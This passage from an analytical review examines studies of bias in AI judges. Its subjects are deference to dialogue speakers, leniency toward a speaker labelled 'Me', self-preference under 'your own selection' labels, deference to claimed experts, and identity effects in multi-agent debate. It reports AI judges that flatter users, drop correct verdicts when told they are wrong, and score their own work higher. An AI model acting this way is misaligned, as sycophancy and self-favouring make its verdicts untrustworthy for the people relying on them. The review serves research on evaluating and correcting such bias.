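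| Judge | Statements endorsed | Speakers endorsed | DDS | Accuracy, statements and speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.1% | 49.5% | −1.1 | 69.6% and 67.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.5% | 41.0% | +9.0 | 63.6% and 62.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.6% | 63.4% | +29.5 | 62.4% and 61.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.0% | 59.9% | +33.8 | 60.4% and 59.2% |

GPT-4o-mini answered yes too rarely in both versions, though attributing the claim to a speaker moved its rate of yes answers somewhat closer to 50%. With the attribution, Gemma and Qwen answered yes too often.

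GPT-4o looks immune to the effect, but only because large shifts in opposite directions cancel out. The scores for each subject are:

| Subject (data set) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit conflicts | +58 | +31 | +87 | +69 |
| Advice (AdvisorQA) | +13 | +33 | +25 | +33 |
| Social situations (SocialIQA) | +1 | +26 | +14 | +40 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +3 | +17 | +27 | +40 |
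| AI-invented answers (HaluEval) | +9 | +11 | +17 | +24 |
| Plausible wrong answers (PlausibleQA) | +5 | +6 | +22 | +28 |
| Stereotypes (BBQ) | +9 | −5 | +14 | +40 |
| Medicine (AMQA) | −10 | −23 | +26 | +7 |
| Competition mathematics (HARP) | −47 | −4 | +36 | +25 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | −53 | −3 | +27 | +33 |

On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o endorsed 71% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones when they were presented as plain statements. When the same answers were attributed to a speaker, it endorsed only 42% and 28%. This set has just 134 questions, but the 95% interval for the score, −66 to −40, is far from zero.

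GPT-4o's three largest shifts came on subjects where its accuracy was below 60% in the statement version. On subjects where it was right at least two thirds of the time, its score stayed within 10 points of zero. The speaker may therefore affect GPT-4o mainly when it can't reliably determine the answer, much as answer position matters most in close comparisons. This pattern isn't general, since Qwen had a score of +40 on BBQ, the subject where it was most accurate.

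### The Reddit conflicts

The highest scores came from a forum where people post a private conversation and ask whether they are overreacting. Rabbani and colleagues transcribed the screenshots, rewrote each post in the third person, and called the poster Speaker 2 and the other party Speaker 1. They then added a sentence of their own, either "Speaker 1 is overreacting" or "Speaker 1 is not overreacting", and presented it to the judge once as a statement and once as a remark by Speaker 2.

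To decide which sentence was true, the researchers took the forum's top-ranked verdict on the poster and reversed it for the other party. This rule is unreliable because both people in a quarrel can overreact, or neither. It affects the accuracy figures but not the DDS, which adds up the rises in agreement with both sentences, whichever one counts as true.

The two sentences contradict each other, so a consistent judge would endorse exactly one of them in each conflict. When Speaker 2 made the remark, Gemma endorsed 75% of the "correct" sentences and 80% of the "incorrect" ones, so it must have agreed with Speaker 2 on both sentences in at least 55% of the conflicts.

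In a second experiment, the researchers had Speaker 1 pass judgment on the poster instead, and all four scores became strongly negative, between −57 and −69. The judges sided with the poster, from whose point of view the story was told, so the earlier scores don't show deference to whoever spoke. Rabbani and colleagues accept that the direction depends on whose side the narrative favors, and take the reversal as support for their design because it shows that attribution still moves the verdict.

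Another explanation is that the judges may have interpreted "Is Speaker 2 correct?" as "Is Speaker 2 in the right?", which is an easy reading at the end of a long quarrel. A judge would then answer yes for a sympathetic poster and no for the poster's opponent, whatever the added sentence claimed. That would produce both the positive and the negative scores. The Reddit test may therefore be measuring something other than deference, which makes it hard to accept the published version's conclusion that deference is two to five times stronger in natural conversations.

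### Is the speaker responsible?

The short question-and-answer tests also have a wording problem. Calling an answer "the correct answer" is a stronger claim than just giving it, as Speaker 2 does. One TruthfulQA question asks what archaeologists spend most of their time doing, and the supposedly wrong answer is "Digging". A judge rejected the statement that this was the correct answer as too simple, because archaeologists also do research, analysis and documentation. It then accepted the same answer from Speaker 2, because digging is one of their main activities. Rabbani and colleagues classify this as self-contradiction, but the judge may have been applying a higher standard to a stronger claim.

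The stronger wording can't easily account for the results in competition mathematics, where an answer such as √14 for the length of a diagonal is either right or wrong. Gemma and Qwen still agreed more with speakers there (+36 and +25), and GPT-4o agreed much less (−47). The wording may well account for part of the rise on TruthfulQA and on requests for advice, where an answer can be acceptable without being the correct one.

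The two studies worded the statement prompt slightly differently, and this affected the scores. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o-mini's results in *From Fact to Judgment* amount to a DDS of +28, compared with +17 in *DialDefer*. Its verdicts on speakers hardly differed between the studies. Most of the gap comes from its verdicts on statements. It endorsed 60% of the true statements in *From Fact to Judgment* and 67% in *DialDefer*. Gemma's score rose from +22 to +27, again almost entirely because of the statements. Scores of 10 points or less therefore deserve little weight, even when they are statistically significant.

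Both versions also list "yes" first, as answer 1. The subtraction would largely cancel out a constant preference for the first answer, but not one that grows when the judge is unsure. Experimenters could test for both problems by showing a question and an answer with no speaker, asking "Is this answer correct?", and swapping the order of "yes" and "no".

Rabbani and colleagues looked in the judges' explanations for the causes of 2,414 flips, cases in which a judge was right about the statement but wrong about the speaker. In 79% of them, the judge accepted a false claim from the speaker after rejecting it as a statement. At least one judge flipped on about half of all items, but all four flipped on only 2%, most of which were Reddit conflicts.

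GPT-4o-mini then sorted the flips into categories that the researchers had developed by reading more than 300 of them. When judges wrongly accepted a claim, the most common fault was incoherence (30%), such as noticing the same flaw both times but excusing it when a speaker made the claim. In another 27% of these cases, the judge called the speaker's feelings or behavior understandable instead of assessing the claim. In 10%, the judge accepted the claim simply because a speaker had made it.

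Among wrong rejections, incoherence was even more common (41%), while contradictions of known facts made up 33% and approval of feelings only 8%. In one case the judge agreed that humans have 24 ribs but still ruled against the speaker who had said so, saying the phrasing "could imply a misunderstanding".

These percentages describe the judges' explanations better than the causes of their mistakes. The reply format puts the verdict before the reasoning, so a judge may have chosen first and justified the choice afterward. The model that sorted the mistakes was also one of the four judges that made them. The analysis covers only flips from right to wrong, so it leaves out the many cases in which attribution to a speaker led a judge to accept a true claim.

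### Changing only the label

A cleaner test keeps the speaker and changes only the speaker's label. Any difference between two labels then comes from the speaker version alone, so the statement prompt no longer matters. Rabbani and colleagues ran this test with GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA. Their starting labels, "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", gave a DDS of 28.0.

| Label of the speaker under judgment | Change in DDS |
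|---|---|
| Letters, gendered names (John and Jane) or names suggesting ethnicity (John and Soroush) | between −5.2 and +2.4 |
| "User" | +1.5 |
| "GPT-4o" | −5.8 |
| "Llama" | −11.5 |
| "LLM" | −16.2 |

The gap between "User" and "LLM" is 17.7 points, which corresponds to a difference of about 9 points in how often the judge agreed. The judge agreed with an AI speaker less than with a human one, but more than with the bare statement. Because a speaker called "LLM" still has a score of about +12, Rabbani and colleagues' description of the gap as a swing from deference to skepticism isn't quite right by their own measure.

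They suggest that models treat disagreeing with a person as worse than disagreeing with an AI. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that GPT-4o-mini had learned to associate language models with errors. Each label appeared equally often with right and wrong answers, so that association didn't help it identify the right answers in this experiment.

The small effect of names is reassuring mainly about this judge and these questions. TruthfulQA asks about topics such as ribs and watermelon seeds, where the speaker's gender has no bearing on the answer. Names could have a different effect in a dispute between John and Jane. Labels that present the speaker as an expert or as the judge itself also need separate consideration, because they are relevant to how much the judge should trust the source.

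All the judges in these two studies date from 2024 or early 2025. The label results come entirely from GPT-4o-mini, which was a small, cheap model even then. Nobody has shown that the 17.7-point gap exists in the models developers use as judges in late 2026.

### Prompts and training against deference

Rabbani and colleagues tried four remedies on Qwen 2.5 7B, the judge with the highest average score. Without them, its score averaged +29.9 across the nine question sets and its accuracy on speakers was 60.3%.

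The first remedy instructed Qwen to think independently, ignore mistakes and opinions in the conversation, and trust its own knowledge. The score fell to +4.4, but accuracy stayed at 60.0% because Qwen endorsed about 13 points fewer of both the correct and the incorrect speakers. The instruction overcorrected on mathematics and medicine, where the score became clearly negative (−19 and −10). The second remedy called the speakers "AI Agent 1" and "AI Agent 2" and told the judge that no humans were involved. It lowered the score to +19.8 and accuracy to 59.0%.

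The other two remedies trained the model on short dialogues made from about 85,000 other questions. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to output the right verdict, raised accuracy to 81.2%. Direct preference optimization, which teaches it to prefer the right verdict to the wrong one, raised accuracy to 77.4%. On TruthfulQA, which neither method used in training, accuracy rose from 67% to 93% with supervised fine-tuning and to 90% with direct preference optimization.

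Rabbani and colleagues report that fine-tuning also overcorrected on three question sets. Their numbers don't support this, because the scores compare the trained model's verdicts on speakers with the untrained model's verdicts on statements. On HaluEval, the fine-tuned judge endorsed 99% of correct speakers and rejected 97% of incorrect ones, yet it scored −19, which is supposed to indicate skepticism. On BBQ it made no mistakes and scored +22, which is supposed to indicate deference. Testing whether training removed the effect of the speaker would require giving the trained model the statements too.

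However, the fine-tuned judge did fail on Reddit, where it endorsed 88% of the "correct" sentences and 88% of the "incorrect" ones. Preference optimization had much the same result. Training on two-line exchanges with a factual answer hadn't prepared the judge for long arguments between two people, which are closer to the transcripts that a judge of debates or disputes would handle.

### When the user objects

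A judge can also receive a claim from the person asking for the verdict. In the second part of *From Fact to Judgment*, after a judge gave a correct verdict, the researchers told it, without giving evidence, that its answer was incorrect and that it should reevaluate.

Most judges abandoned many of their verdicts. GPT-4o-mini kept only 10% of its correct verdicts on true statements and 34% of those on speakers who made true statements. Llama 3.1 8B kept almost none of either, while Gemma 3 12B kept 29% and 66%. The paper's heading for this part states that conversational framing makes judges less robust, but these figures for true claims suggest the opposite. On false claims, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B also kept more of their verdicts when a speaker was involved, while Gemma and Mistral Small 3 showed little difference.

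Because the judge had only two options, telling it that one was wrong amounted to telling it to pick the other. The researchers also challenged only correct verdicts, so the test can't distinguish a judge that sensibly reconsiders from one that always gives in. Still, the collapse is far larger than the shifts from adding a speaker. Kim and Khashabi found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models endorse a counterargument more readily when a user sends it as a follow-up than when they evaluate both arguments together. A judge may therefore be much more likely to agree with a speaker in the transcript if it takes that speaker to be the user.

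### One speaker called "Me"

In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton came close to testing this by changing a single label. They used arguments between Wikipedia editors from the Conversations Gone Awry collection, in which crowdworkers had marked personal attacks. They kept conversations with exactly one attack, which always came in the last turn. Each conversation had about three editors on average.

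In the neutral version, every turn carries the editor's username. In the others, one editor's username becomes "Me", both in the speaker labels and in the list of possible answers. Everything the editors wrote stays the same. The judge then answers one of three questions:

- Does the conversation end in a personal attack?
- Who made a personal attack?
- Whose behavior was more problematic?

The third question has no official answer, so the researchers counted how often the judge blamed the attacker. They also ran every test with the final turn removed, to see how less information affects the judge. The results below are averages over four judges.

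| Question | All usernames | Attacker is "Me" | Another editor is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack shown** | | | |
| Judge blames the attacker | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% |
| Judge identifies the attacker | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| Judge detects an attack | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| **Attack hidden** | | | |
| Judge blames the attacker | 48.2% | 38.3% | 54.8% |
| Judge identifies the attacker | 46.3% | 40.0% | 48.5% |
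| Judge detects an attack | 29.7% | 29.9% | 29.4% |

Calling the attacker "Me" reduced blame by 8.2 points when the attack was in plain view and by 9.9 points when it was not. It barely changed whether the judges detected an attack, so missed attacks don't explain the drop in blame. Farzi and colleagues confirmed this by looking only at cases in which the judge had detected the attack, where blame still fell from 67.7% to 57.7%.

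The version that hides the attack still asks the judge who made it, so low accuracy there doesn't show a flaw in the judge. The drop in accuracy from 46.3% to 40.0% is still informative, because the judge had the same text both times.

Farzi and colleagues also report that up to 40.6% of verdicts blaming the attacker changed when the attacker became "Me". Part of this is random variation, because the judges' replies were sampled randomly. Unlike Lukassen and colleagues, the experimenters didn't subtract the changes that repetition alone would cause. On the detection question with the attack hidden, 17.1% of "yes" verdicts also changed, although the overall rate of "yes" stayed level. The drops in the table are better evidence because random changes in both directions tend to cancel out.

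The effect varied widely between judges. With the attack shown, blame fell by 19.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.2 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only by 3.1 for Mistral 7B and 2.1 for GPT-4.1-mini. Mistral and GPT-4.1-mini improved slightly at identifying the attacker. GPT-4.1-mini was also the most accurate of the four at both identifying and blaming the attacker in the neutral version. Llama and Qwen, both small open models, account for most of the average effect, so the average is weak evidence of how a stronger judge would behave.

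### Why the other perspective seems to help

When an editor other than the attacker appeared as "Me", the judges blamed the attacker more often than in the neutral version. Farzi and colleagues argue that this happens because a judge that tends to avoid answering "Me" has one fewer option to consider, not because taking the perspective of someone who attacked nobody improves judgment.

Suppose a judge in a two-person dispute picks the attacker 60% of the time and the other editor 40%. If renaming the other editor "Me" halves that editor's chance of being picked to 20%, the attacker's chance must rise to 80%. With five editors, the judge might pick the attacker 60% of the time and each of the other four 10%. If renaming one of those four "Me" halves that editor's chance to 5%, the missing 5 points are shared among the remaining four people. The attacker gains only about 3 points if they are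 split in proportion to earlier chances. In both cases, the judge picks the attacker more often without understanding the dispute any better.

When the attack was shown, calling another editor "Me" raised the judges' accuracy in identifying the attacker by 13.1 points in two-person conversations but lowered it by 0.7 points in six-person conversations. When the attack was hidden, the gain shrank from 16.2 points with two people to 1.1 with six. If the change of perspective had improved the judges' reasoning, it should have helped in larger groups too.

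The order of the answers may also contribute. In the example prompts that Farzi and colleagues print, "Me" comes last in the list of answers whichever editor it stands for. The attacker is second in the neutral list and stays second as "Me", but moves to first when the other editor becomes "Me". If other prompts did the same, some of the apparent gain could be position bias. The fall in blame when the attacker is "Me" doesn't have this problem, at least in this example, because the attacker's position doesn't change.

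### Does the judge take "Me" to be the user?

Farzi and colleagues relate their result to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. This interpretation requires the judge to treat "Me" as the person who sent the prompt. The prompt begins with "Here is a conversation" and doesn't identify "Me", but the assumption is natural because someone who copies a chat from their own phone might well label their messages that way.

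Two other explanations would produce the same drop in blame. The first is that the judge may have learned that first-person narrators are usually in the right. Farzi and colleagues point out that narrators in collections of such stories are less often at fault than the other people involved, and the Reddit forum in *DialDefer* sided with the poster in 250 of 280 cases. A judge relying on this pattern would favor "Me" even if it had no tendency to please the user.

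The second explanation is the answer format. To blame this speaker, the judge must answer "Me". In a model's own reply, that word would normally refer to the model, so the judge may avoid it as an odd answer or as an accusation against itself. Mistral 7B seems less affected. When "Me" was an innocent editor and the attack was shown, it blamed "Me" 21% of the time, compared with 10% for Llama 3.1 8B.

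Small changes to the prompt could distinguish between these explanations. Numbering the speakers in the list of answers would let the judge blame "Me" without using that label. Telling the judge that the sender found the conversation online and took no part in it would remove the reason to flatter "Me" but keep the first-person label. If the judge still blamed "Me" less, sycophancy toward the user would be an unlikely cause.

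Evidence on newer models is indirect. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* tested three models from the GPT-5.4 family on morally ambiguous scenarios and found that their ratings changed with the prompt, most consistently when the user had stated a negative rating. A stated rating is more explicit than the label "Me", which only suggests that the user is involved. In the label tests on GPT-4o-mini, calling a speaker "User" raised the score by only 1.5 points, but those tests used factual questions, where there was no one to blame. A chat role, such as the user tag, may also be a stronger signal than a name typed into the transcript.

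Someone who wants a fair verdict now can replace "Me" with a neutral name before the judge sees the transcript. This is easy in a chat log, but a first-person complaint has to be rewritten, as Rabbani and colleagues did with the Reddit posts. The reversed scores in their experiment suggest that a story can still favor its author after every "I" is removed.

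## Experiments that change who the source is said to be

The label "Me" may have made a speaker look like the user. Other labels present the source as the judge itself or as someone who should know the answer.

### "Your own selection"

A model that gives its own writing high scores may be biased, or it may simply write well. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reduces this problem by taking the writing out of the task. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a shared list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The same models scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, "tellability" (whether the story would have a point) and "dimensionality" (whether the ingredients give one another meaning).

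Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 did so by more than a point, but most other judges also rated its selections highly. The experimenters adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that barely distinguished between selections. The remaining judges then favored their own selections by an average of 0.003 points.

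They next tested the labels on selections of similar quality. For each judge, they formed 40 pairs, each with one selection by the judge and one by another model. The judge's blind scores for the two had to be within 0.25 points on average and within one point on every quality. The judge then scored each selection separately, three times labeled as "your own selection" and three times as the work of "another language model". Each label was true for half of the selections, which separates the effect of the label from that of the true author.

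| Quality | Score with the "own" label minus score with the "other" label |
|---|---|
| Originality | +0.53 |
| Dimensionality | +0.57 |
| Coherence | +0.29 |
| Tellability | +0.32 |
| Average | +0.43 |

The true author had no statistically significant effect on any of the four qualities. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label.

"Bidirectional" means that the labels moved scores both up and down from the blind scores. Six judges raised selections labeled as their own and lowered those labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reliably did only the first, and GPT-5.5 only the second. Across all ten judges, the "own" label added an average of 0.15 points and the "other" label subtracted 0.28. The sizes of these two shifts are less certain than the gap between the labels, because only the labeled prompts included a remark that the ingredients had seemed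 the most useful for writing a story. That remark could have shifted every labeled score. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, gave lower scores under both labels.

The experimenters repeated the test with research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

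### When the label is a model's name

A label such as "Claude" works as a self-label only if the judge knows it is Claude. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested this with a word game. Each model saw two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and had to put one next to each word in a list of good and bad words. On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 made the choice that flattered their own name 87% to 98% of the time.

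The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through its API, the interface for developers. It favored its own name 51% of the time against Claude and 53% against Gemini, which is close to chance. The API leaves out the website's opening instructions, which seem to include the model's name. Adding one line that told GPT-4o it was ChatGPT brought both figures back above 90%. When the line said it was Gemini instead, GPT-4o favored GPT over Gemini in only 0.2% of its choices. The assigned identity had a weaker effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose preference for Gemini over GPT fell from 99% to 56% when the researchers told it that it was GPT.

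The game forces a choice and has no right answers, so a model with only a slight preference could score close to 100%. A high score is better evidence that the preference follows the assigned identity than that the preference is strong enough to change a verdict.

On real documents, the effect of a model's own name is much less consistent. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three recent models to score the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Claude" to "Document_from_Gemini", and repeated each combination 152 times. Compared with rivals' names, a judge's own name lowered the score by 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.04 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and raised it by 0.05 for Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't tell the judges which model they were, so they may not have recognized their own names. In a second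 experiment, with 90 AI-written texts, he found some self-preference.

The averages are small, but some single documents showed larger effects. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge, adding its own name lowered the score of a book excerpt by 0.56 points and raised the score of a sample exam answer by 0.75. Four documents are too few to show why the effects differ. The way the judge receives the text also matters. In Popov's main set-up, the exam answer scored 3.56 without a name and 4.25 with Claude's name. When another Claude model passed the same text to the judge, it scored 5.57 without a name and 5.58 with Claude's name.

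The labels "human" and "AI" alone can also change a verdict. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and 13 AI models compared literary passages, and both groups chose the AI-written passages more often when the labels presented them as human work. The pattern remained with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". Similarly, GPT-4o-mini agreed less with speakers called "LLM" than with those called "User". But Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave Popov's documents slightly higher scores on average when the filename named an AI model.

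### Claimed expertise

Experimenters have tested titles such as "physician" on models answering exam questions, on judges discussing a verdict and on agents reconsidering their own answers.

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question they added the line "A [person] thinks the answer is [X]", with no reason given. They kept the question and the wording of the line the same and varied the person's expertise across four levels. The table shows how accuracy changed for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the medical questions. Without an endorsement, the model answered 54.3% of them correctly.

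| Who endorses an answer | Endorses the right answer | Endorses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

The pattern is clear at the top of the scale but odd at the bottom, where even a correct endorsement by a student lowered accuracy. The paper's text describes the first-year student's effect as near zero, which doesn't match its table. Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as easy to sway as others. But they read the answers from the models' probabilities for each letter, without letting the models write out any reasoning, and a model that reasons first might behave differently.

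In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents running on the same model spend 12 turns discussing which of two texts was better. The first to speak had the role "General Public", and the second had a role such as "Judge", "Leader" or "Expert". The researchers recorded how often the first agent agreed with the verdict the second had reached after its opening turn.

With DeepSeek R1, agreement with the "Expert" on one set of texts was 82.5% before the Expert had spoken and 92.5% by the fourth turn. Ordinary persuasion could explain that rise. For a stricter test, the researchers took finished discussions between two "General Public" agents and changed only the second agent's role, leaving the words of the discussion the same.

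| Model and role of the second agent | Agreement at turn 1 | Agreement at turn 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, "General Public" | 93.8% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek R1, "Expert" | 85.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o, "General Public" | 91.3% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o, "Expert" | 65.0% | 70.0% |

The researchers conclude that agents in authoritative roles keep their position while ordinary agents change theirs. The evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second. An agent called "Expert" was less likely to adopt the first speaker's verdict, even though the discussion was identical. But by turn 4, the first agent agreed with an "Expert" no more often than with another member of the public, and much less often when the agents ran on GPT-4o. The label mainly changed the verdict of the agent that had it. Part of GPT-4o's low agreement comes from ties, because its authoritative agents often gave both texts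 the same score.

### An expert who disagrees

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) studies agents that revise their own answers. A model reads an excerpt from a medical, scientific or legal document and answers a yes-or-no question about it. It then reconsiders its answer in three separate versions of the prompt. In the first, nobody objects. In the second, "another assistant" gives the opposite answer, and in the third, that assistant is a specialist in the field. Neither opponent gives a reason, and the question, excerpt and first answer stay the same.

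GPT-4o-mini changed 10.0% of its correct answers when the opponent was anonymous and 16.9% when the opponent was labeled a specialist. The specialist label made four of the five models in the main test change their answers more often. Compared with anonymous disagreement, the label's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.2 percentage points to a gain of 2.4, because some of the extra changes corrected mistakes.

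Whether revision helps depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, h the share of right answers that the model abandons, and b the share of wrong answers that it corrects. With only two possible answers, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)b − ah.

Revision therefore helps only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that starts at 90% accuracy must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. In a version of the test where the specialist also gave an argument, GPT-4o-mini started at 91.8%. It corrected 70.0% of its wrong answers and abandoned 27.7% of its right ones. Its accuracy fell by 19.7 points because it had so few wrong answers to correct.

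To isolate the effect of the label, Tang and Lin attributed the same two-sentence argument to the anonymous assistant and the specialist. The specialist label raised the rate of changed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 points in GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In four newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, the average increase was 2.0 points.

When opponents gave no reasons, three models abandoned a total of 171 correct answers, which fell to 76 when the models were told to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change. When the opponent argued for a wrong answer, the same instruction lowered Claude Sonnet 4's rate of switching to that answer only from 24.7% to 20.2%, and had no significant effect on the newer models.

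### Is it a mistake to heed the label?

Mammen and colleagues regard deference to titles as a vulnerability because models "prioritize source credibility over semantic correctness". But a source's credibility is also evidence about what is correct, and Bayes' theorem determines how much weight to give it.

Suppose a judge considers answers A and B equally likely, and a source with a verified record of being right about such questions 90% of the time supports A. The source would support A 90% of the time if A were right and 10% of the time if B were right. The judge should therefore multiply its 1 to 1 odds by 90/10, which gives 9 to 1 in favor of A. Ignoring the source would be a mistake.

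If the judge had instead started 90% sure of B, the same source would bring the odds to even. This assumes the judge and the source make their mistakes independently. If the same misleading sentence could fool both, their opinions together count for less than two independent opinions.

When anyone in a debate can freely claim to be an expert, the judge has to ask how much more often the right side makes the claim than the wrong side. If both sides make it equally often, the odds stay at 1 to 1, so the label gives the judge no reason to favor either side. If claims are partly checked, the result falls in between. For example, if half of the people with the title are real experts who are right 90% of the time, and the others are right 50% of the time, then a person with the title is right 70% of the time, which justifies odds of 7 to 3.

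The results for DeepSeek-R1 look better by this standard. It answered 92.4% of the medical questions correctly when the physician endorsed the right answer and 18.7% when the physician endorsed a wrong one. With a physician who was right 90% of the time, it would average 85.0%, far above the 54.3% it achieved alone, though always copying the physician would average 90%. With a physician who was right half the time, as in the experiment, it would average 55.6%, which is close to its accuracy alone, even though the physician would decide many of its answers.

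Tang and Lin's specialist always contradicts the model's first answer. If the model is right 91.8% of the time, the specialist is right only 8.2% of the time, which is much worse than a coin toss. The model has no information about this, so its loss of accuracy isn't evidence that listening to real specialists would be a mistake. Tang and Lin argue that models should check disagreement against the excerpt, which nearly always contains what they need to answer. That is good advice for a model that reads the excerpt reliably, but a model that can't may do better to rely on a specialist with a proven record.

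The models responded to what the prompt claimed about the specialist's reliability. In a test without arguments, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 7.8% of its answers when a specialist disagreed. Saying that the specialist had a good track record raised this to 8.8%, while adding "but they may be wrong" lowered it to 1.4%. Both changes are in the right direction, but the second is suspiciously large, since any specialist may be wrong.

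The "own" label is harder to defend in this way because a judge's earlier choice is not an independent opinion. The judge had also scored the matched selections almost equally when it wasn't told whose they were.

### Panels whose members see one another's answers

Some systems ask several models the same question, show them one another's answers and let them reconsider before a vote. The prompt usually tells each model which answer is its own. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the effect of this information mathematically.

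In their model, an agent has a certain amount of belief in each possible answer and picks an answer with a probability proportional to that belief. Seeing an answer adds to the belief in it. The agent's own previous answer adds an amount w_own, and a peer's answer adds w_peer. When the two disagree, "conformity" is the chance that the agent switches to the peer's answer, and "obstinacy" is the chance that it repeats its own. The gap between them is

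conformity − obstinacy = [(β_peer − β_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / S,

where β_peer and β_own are the agent's earlier beliefs in the two answers, and S is its total belief after the update. The first difference comes from what the agent already thought, and the second only from who gave the answer.

Suppose an agent has 3 units of belief in its own answer, 2 in its peer's, and none in any other. Its own answer adds 1 unit and the peer's adds 4, so the beliefs become 4 and 6. The agent then switches to the peer's answer 60% of the time, although it started with more belief in its own. If each answer had added 2.5 units, the beliefs would be 5.5 and 4.5, and the agent would switch 45% of the time.

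To make agents weigh their own answers and their peers' equally, the researchers anonymized the answers. The new prompt lists both answers as opinions from agents, in random order, without telling the agent which one is its own. In the main experiments, each of five copies of a model saw one other copy's answer. With names visible, Qwen2.5-32B switched to its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements on medical questions and kept its own in 19.2%, a gap of 60.8 percentage points. With anonymous answers, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%, a gap of 2.4 points. Visible names pushed agents toward their peers' answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set.

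Anonymity also reduced the agents' harmful changes of answer more than their helpful ones. Qwen2.5-32B became 64.3% less likely to abandon a right answer for a peer's wrong one, but only 14.9% less likely to abandon a wrong answer for a peer's right one.

Identical copies should produce a gap near zero when nothing in the prompt shows which answer belongs to the agent, because neither answer then has an advantage on average. They also write in the same style, so the main experiments couldn't test whether an agent recognizes its own writing. When Choi, Zhu and Li gave the copies different personas, such as doctor, mathematician and programmer, the gaps under anonymity were somewhat larger, between 0.055 and 0.083. Those gaps could come from recognizable answers or from real differences in what the agents believed.

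Removing a name leaves the other clues to the author in place. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, a simple classifier given only a selection of ingredients identified which of the ten models had made it with 50.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The judges in that experiment showed no sign of using these clues, but ordinary text contains many more.

Style can also suggest expertise. Mammen and colleagues measured how a model's internal activity differed between reading correct answers in a professor's style and in a high-school student's, with no titles in the text. Subtracting that difference from the model's activity while it answered new questions made it less likely to follow an expert who endorsed a wrong answer. This suggests that titles and an expert tone affect the model in partly the same way, so a debater whose title is removed could keep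 some of its benefit by sounding like an expert. Anonymizing names also leaves the chat role unchanged, and a judge may be more lenient toward an action that appears in its own assistant turn.

### When judges debate the verdict

Developers sometimes hope that discussion among judges will cancel out their biases. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two arrangements. In the first, a judge scores two answers, a critic challenges its verdict for up to three rounds, and the judge makes the final decision. The prompt encourages the critic to disagree. In the second, several judges score the answers independently, and a "meta-judge" reads their verdicts and either selects one or writes its own.

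The researchers measured how often the final verdict stayed the same after they changed one feature of the prompt. They swapped the answers, lengthened one, added a claim that most people preferred one, or asked the judges to reason before scoring. Consistency fell in the first round of debate for every pairing of judge and critic, and later rounds didn't restore it. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the answers were swapped fell from 82.1% to 71.5% after one round and was 71.7% after three. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 79.3% to 64.8%.

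Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias but, unlike Lukassen and colleagues, they don't subtract the changes in verdict that repetition alone would cause. There could be many of these, because a debate adds several pieces of generated text between the prompt and the verdict, and each can differ between runs. Consistency fell for all four changes to the prompt, but added randomness would also produce this. The experiment does show that verdicts were less stable after a debate, which is reason enough not to assume that discussion makes judges more reliable.

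The meta-judges did better. Their consistency was slightly lower than a single judge's overall, typically by less than 2%, but sometimes higher when the answers swapped places. On one set of questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict after a swap 79.3% of the time when it judged alone and 85.4% of the time when it read four judges' verdicts before writing its own.

The choice of critic also mattered. Ma and colleagues tested a critic modified so that the order of the answers couldn't affect it. After three rounds of debate with this critic, 83.1% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the first set of questions stayed the same when the answers were swapped, compared with 79.3% without debate and 64.8% after it debated a copy of itself. Adding the modified model to a meta-judge's pool made little difference, because the meta-judge selected its verdicts no more often than the other models' verdicts.

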